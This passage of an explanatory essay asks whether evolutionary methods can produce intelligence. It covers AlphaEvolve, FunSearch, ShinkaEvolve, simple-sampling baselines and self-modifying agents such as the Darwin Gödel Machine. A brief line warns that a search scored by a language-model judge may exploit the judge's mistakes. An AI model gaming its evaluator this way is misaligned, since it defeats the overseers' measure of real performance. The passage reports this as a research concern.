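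*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Real and colleagues, left much more to evolution. Each candidate was a short program with separate parts for setting up, predicting and learning, built from basic mathematical operations. Starting from empty programs, with no learning method specified, evolution produced small neural networks that learned by gradient descent. On simplified image tasks, the best evolved program was right 84% of the time, against 82% for a comparable hand-designed network. The tasks were small enough that an enormous number of programs could be tested.

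Evolution in nature also produced learners. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan simulated animals whose brains had 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 arrangements, about a million, was useful. A gene could fix a connection as present, fix it as absent or leave it open, and each animal had 1,000 guesses at its open connections. About three animals in a thousand started with no wrong connection fixed, and so had a chance of guessing the useful arrangement. Those with more correct connections already fixed found it sooner and left more offspring. Learning therefore gave partly correct arrangements an advantage they would otherwise have lacked, which let evolution approach the useful one gradually.

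Letting animals guess during their lives reduced the number of lives needed, but not the amount of computation. With 1,000 animals making up to 1,000 guesses each, one generation could use about a million guesses, roughly enough to try every arrangement once. An animal uses far fewer resources to make a guess than to live a whole life, but a computer has to simulate every guess. An engineer gains more by having each candidate learn through gradient descent, which doesn't rely on guessing.

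*A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, gives another reason to think that evolution didn't set the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information. Listing the connections of 10^11 neurons, with 1,000 each, would take several hundred thousand times as much, so the genome must contain rules for building a brain. Zador thinks those rules give animals much of their behaviour at birth, so he compares the training of an artificial network partly to evolution and only partly to an animal's learning. If he is right, natural selection searched a much smaller space than an evolution strategy does when it adjusts every weight separately.

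The outer loop still takes a lot of compute because each design it tests needs its own training run. Testing 20,000 designs with training runs as large as Grok 4's would take 10^31 FLOP. This is a ten-billionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution, but far more compute than anyone can obtain. Researchers avoid most of it by testing small versions, but the best small design may not be the best large one.

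### What this does to the two arguments

The success of gradient descent supports the argument from problem difficulty, because it shows that engineers can build very capable systems without understanding how they work. But the stronger this evidence becomes, the less it matters how hard it was for natural selection to produce intelligence.

Gradient descent supports the argument from evolutionary algorithms only indirectly. It reaches fluent language from random weights through many small changes, so the landscape can't be all plains and spikes. An evolution strategy could in principle follow much the same slope. For a network with a trillion weights, the linear formula suggests that this would take roughly a trillion times as much compute. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would then take between 10^38 and 10^39 FLOP, at least a hundred times less than Cotra's 10^41.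 A low effective dimension would reduce the compute further, but the results on training from scratch show little sign of one.

Even this run would learn from text written by people, as runs that use gradient descent do, so it would provide little evidence about what a genetic algorithm could produce starting from a few nerve cells.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies may be necessary for superintelligence because they need only a score for the final result, with no human guidance on the steps. But GRPO also learned from final results in their own experiments, so this is no reason to think evolution is necessary. Evolution may still be useful for fine-tuning because of its advantages in variety and memory use. Nobody is likely to spend a trillion times as much to repeat the rest of training by selection, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms may remain untested even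 if it is correct.

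## Evolutionary search in which language models write the changes

Engineers can also train a language model by gradient descent and then use it in an evolutionary algorithm to write the changes that a genetic algorithm would make at random. Since 2023, systems of this kind have set mathematical records and sped up working software. It is less clear how much of this success comes from evolution, because the language model has already learned a great deal about mathematics and code.

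### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system, which they built at Google DeepMind to evolve computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, with marks around the parts that may change, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run but can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The system then repeats these steps:

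1. It picks a parent from a store of scored programs, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or a research paper.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent and runs the evaluator on the result.
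5. It adds promising programs to the store with their scores.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, describes this as a loop that mimics natural selection, with the evaluator as the fitness function. Someone who knew the genetic algorithms of the 1970s would find only the third step unfamiliar.

AlphaEvolve combines the grid method MAP-Elites with islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side, to prevent one kind of program from filling the store. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as features that can keep the store varied. The language model can then reuse an idea from a long program even if a short one has a better score.

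An AlphaEvolve run needs only thousands of candidates, so the user can use as much as 100 hours of computing to score each one. To save time, AlphaEvolve can test a candidate on easy cases first and continue to harder ones only if the candidate does well.

### What replaces random mutation

Random mutation was the weak point of earlier attempts to evolve programs, because most random changes break a program. A language model has learned from human code what working programs look like, so the programs it changes are much more likely to run and do something sensible.

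In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a language model is asked to improve a program that trains a network to classify images. It replaces Adam, the form of gradient descent the program uses, with a variant called AdamW, and sets a value for weight decay, which discourages large weights. The edit adds 20 characters. Characters chosen at random from the 95 on a keyboard would match them about once in 4 × 10^39 attempts, even if they were inserted in the right places. Genetic programming would have better odds because it inserts whole instructions, but it would insert this one only by chance. The reason given in the language model's reply is that AdamW is generally a better choice than Adam. Researchers discovered that, and the model learned it from what people wrote.

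In a single reply, the model adds three blocks of layers to the network and adjusts the existing ones. Changing several parts at once can let a language model cross a fitness valley that small random changes rarely would.

Joel Lehman, one of the inventors of novelty search, and his colleagues had already tried the idea in a system named Evolution through Large Models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the language models in it as "intelligent mutation operators". Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used the idea to construct new mathematical objects, and AlphaEvolve is its direct successor. Novikov and colleagues compare the two:

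| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10 or 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, background and detailed results |
| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |

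AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates than FunSearch, and the last row of the table suggests why. In ablations, experiments that remove or weaken one part of a system, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with a better language model. FunSearch relied on small models and a huge number of attempts, while AlphaEvolve relies much more on what its language model knows when it writes each change.

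### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers). The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of two-by-two blocks, so using his method to multiply the grids, and again for each product of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

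Among methods that work on blocks and with ordinary numbers, 49 multiplications had been the record for 56 years. Mathematicians already knew methods with fewer, but those don't work on blocks, so they can't be used repeatedly on larger matrices. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, applying the new method at six levels takes 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, about 12% fewer.

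*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for lists of multiplications, rather than the list of 48 itself. The starting program used ordinary gradient descent to adjust the coefficients of a candidate method until the method gave nearly the right product. Fifteen mutations then changed how the program chose its first guesses, took each step and measured error. Some added random noise to help the program explore, and others penalised coefficients that weren't whole or half numbers. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number so that an approximate method would not be accepted as exact.

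This successful evolutionary search therefore used gradient descent in two places, in training the language model and in the program that the model rewrote. Selection determined which versions of the program to develop further.

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) converts AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only fractions and whole numbers. This version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. The paper also mentions that someone had announced a similar result earlier, so it is less certain than the publicity suggested that AlphaEvolve was first. Nobody knows whether 48 is the minimum, and the proven lower bound is 34, according to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026). *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*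 (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to the related question of how quickly the amount of computation grows as matrices become very large.

AlphaEvolve also improved the records for 13 other matrix sizes. Novikov and colleagues then tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Solving each problem means finding an object with certain properties, which a short program can check.

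### Gains that companies report

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. Novikov and colleagues report a better way to schedule jobs in data centres, a simpler circuit for the company's AI chips and faster training of the language model that AlphaEvolve uses. According to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the company claims to have saved 0.7% of its total computing resources. People outside Google can check a method for multiplying matrices but not this figure.

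Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, gives a longer list of achievements. It reports that AlphaEvolve made Google's Spanner database write 20% less surplus data to storage, and that in two days it found better rules for managing fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also reports 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. On a problem in running electricity grids, a neural network went from finding workable solutions in 14% of cases to finding them in over 88%. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't say how many projects failed or how well its engineers would have done by asking the same language model for improvements without an evolutionary loop.

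The list includes better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers but does not give the new values. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees a group of a given size who all know one another, or a group of a given size who are all strangers. For groups of three, the number is six. To show that five guests are too few, a mathematician needs only one pattern of acquaintances among five people that contains neither group. In larger cases too, a good pattern is hard to find but a program can check it, which suits AlphaEvolve well.

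Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to all of them in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The second announcement quotes satisfied customers, including the payments company Klarna, which says it doubled the training speed of a large model after testing nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. A laboratory at Old Dominion University says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates "with no prior knowledge of that literature". This claim is doubtful, because the language model in AlphaEvolve was probably trained on some of that literature.

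### How much the evolutionary part adds

AlphaEvolve's code is private, so independent researchers tend to test open systems. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes one from the company Sakana AI that aims to find good programs with fewer candidates. The system balances choosing the best parents against choosing less explored ones, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to use. It beat AlphaEvolve at packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The run took 150 generations and cost about $12.

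*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether such machinery is necessary by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. (Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve.) Independent sampling uses a language model to generate many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, shows the model three of those that ran, chosen at random regardless of score, and then generates 20 more. It starts again after ten rounds.

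Each method had $20 to spend per problem, the same prompts and language models from the same family. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows four of the nine. A lower score is better for the uncertainty inequality, which concerns waves and their frequencies, and a higher score is better for the others. The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size, here in 11 dimensions.

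| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

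In sequential sampling, new programs inherit from old ones, as in evolution, but a program's score doesn't affect its chance of becoming a parent. Selection by score happens only at the end, when the researchers pick the best program. If sequential sampling does as well as a full evolutionary system, repeated selection by score adds little at this budget, and most of the progress comes from the language model.

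The bottom two rows of the table are a reason for caution, because AlphaEvolve did far better on them than any of the $20 methods, which failed even to reach the old records. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the comparison can't show whether selection made the difference. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. They expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets, and cite Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), whose team included some of AlphaEvolve's developers and spent hundreds of dollars per experiment. They found that a very simple system could compete with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

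People's choices made a bigger difference than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt was full of hints from an expert, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the old record by 0.0002. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

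Some developers report that the details of the search do matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system, which beat ShinkaEvolve and a similar program on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, and it included only elaborate systems, not simple sampling.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) offers stronger evidence. The system writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It can divide a goal into smaller ones, repair a failed step using the error message, or reuse a result it has already proved. On 60 competition problems, it solved an average of 32 over five runs. With the same language model and amount of computing, it solved 14 without reusing results, 11 without dividing goals and 9 without making repairs.

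Combining pieces probably works so well here because the checker can approve each piece separately, whereas the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road received only a total score. The mathematical problems that Gideoni and colleagues used also give only a total score, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Evolving the programmer

If a language model can improve a program, it can also improve the program that controls how it works. A coding agent is a language model plus code that lets it open files, run tests and try again. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. Useful proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code and tests the new version. The archive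 keeps a range of agents instead of only the best.

The hope is that an agent that is better at writing code will also be better at improving itself. But the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its designers' rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Some successors remove part of this restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a system named Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, to try to select directly for evolvability.

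Repeated attempts can produce large gains without evolution. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. The agent fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each, and produced at least one correct fix for 56% with up to 250 independent attempts at each. The user still needs a reliable test to pick out the correct fix, so an agent that succeeds on the first attempt is more useful. But evolving such an agent also takes many attempts, so a fair comparison would give evolution and repeated attempts the same total budget.

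Chance can also make an evolved agent look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues examined systems that design agents to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Scoring one design usually costs between $1 and $10, and they estimate that one published run of 30 generations cost $300. Designers save money by scoring each agent on only about 100 answers. At the noise levels in the study, such a score is typically off by about two percentage points from the agent's true accuracy. The best of 50 equally good agents would then appear about five points better than the rest.

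In the experiment, the winning agents' accuracy fell by more than ten points on new questions, probably in part because the new questions were harder. All of the agents did worse than the simple human-designed method of asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers retested the most promising designs before choosing one, even independent sampling found an agent about as good as the simple method.

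### Tasks without an evaluator

All of these systems need a fitness function that a computer can run thousands of times. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, which rules out much of chemistry, biology and medicine unless there is a trustworthy simulator. A company strategy is also hard to test this way because it may take years to succeed or fail, and people don't agree on how to score an essay, a law or the importance of a scientific question.

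A language model can act as the judge. AlphaEvolve can already use one to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity. But the search may then find programs that exploit the judge's mistakes, just as Sims's creatures fell over to earn points for speed.

Even when an evaluator is possible, it can take a lot of work to build. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The retailer Coolblue, a Google customer, wanted better demand forecasts. Its evaluator combined accuracy over 7 and 28 days, with an extra penalty for forecasts that were too low, because the company knew that running out of stock is costly.

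General intelligence still has no such evaluator. Even a large collection of tests in coding, mathematics and other subjects would leave out whatever its designers hadn't thought to measure.

### Whether this reproduces natural selection

These systems can satisfy Lewontin's three conditions, none of which requires variation to be random, so it is reasonable to call the process selection.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that selection can produce intelligence where there was none before. A system that starts with a language model can't test this, because the ability to write a sensible change is already a large part of what the engineer wanted to evolve.

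Defenders can answer that natural selection also built on its earlier products, such as the opsins in eyes and the organisation of the genome. On this view, a language model is a very good source of variation, and using one is no more cheating than inheriting a well-organised genome.

The comparison is fair as a defence of the method, but it doesn't support the argument. Natural selection produced the opsins and the genome, whereas a language model gets its knowledge from human writing by gradient descent. Defenders could reply that evolution also produced people, but then the total has to include the computation that produced them, including whatever part of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP was necessary. The method is feasible because engineers don't have to repeat that computation, but this means they are extending the results of natural evolution rather than reproducing them.

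A better test would be to start with a language model never trained on human code, let it suggest changes to very simple programs, and train it only on the changes that selection keeps. If its suggestions kept improving, selection would be building its own source of useful variation, as it may have done with the genome. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of its own language model, but this was not such a test because the model still learned from what people had written.
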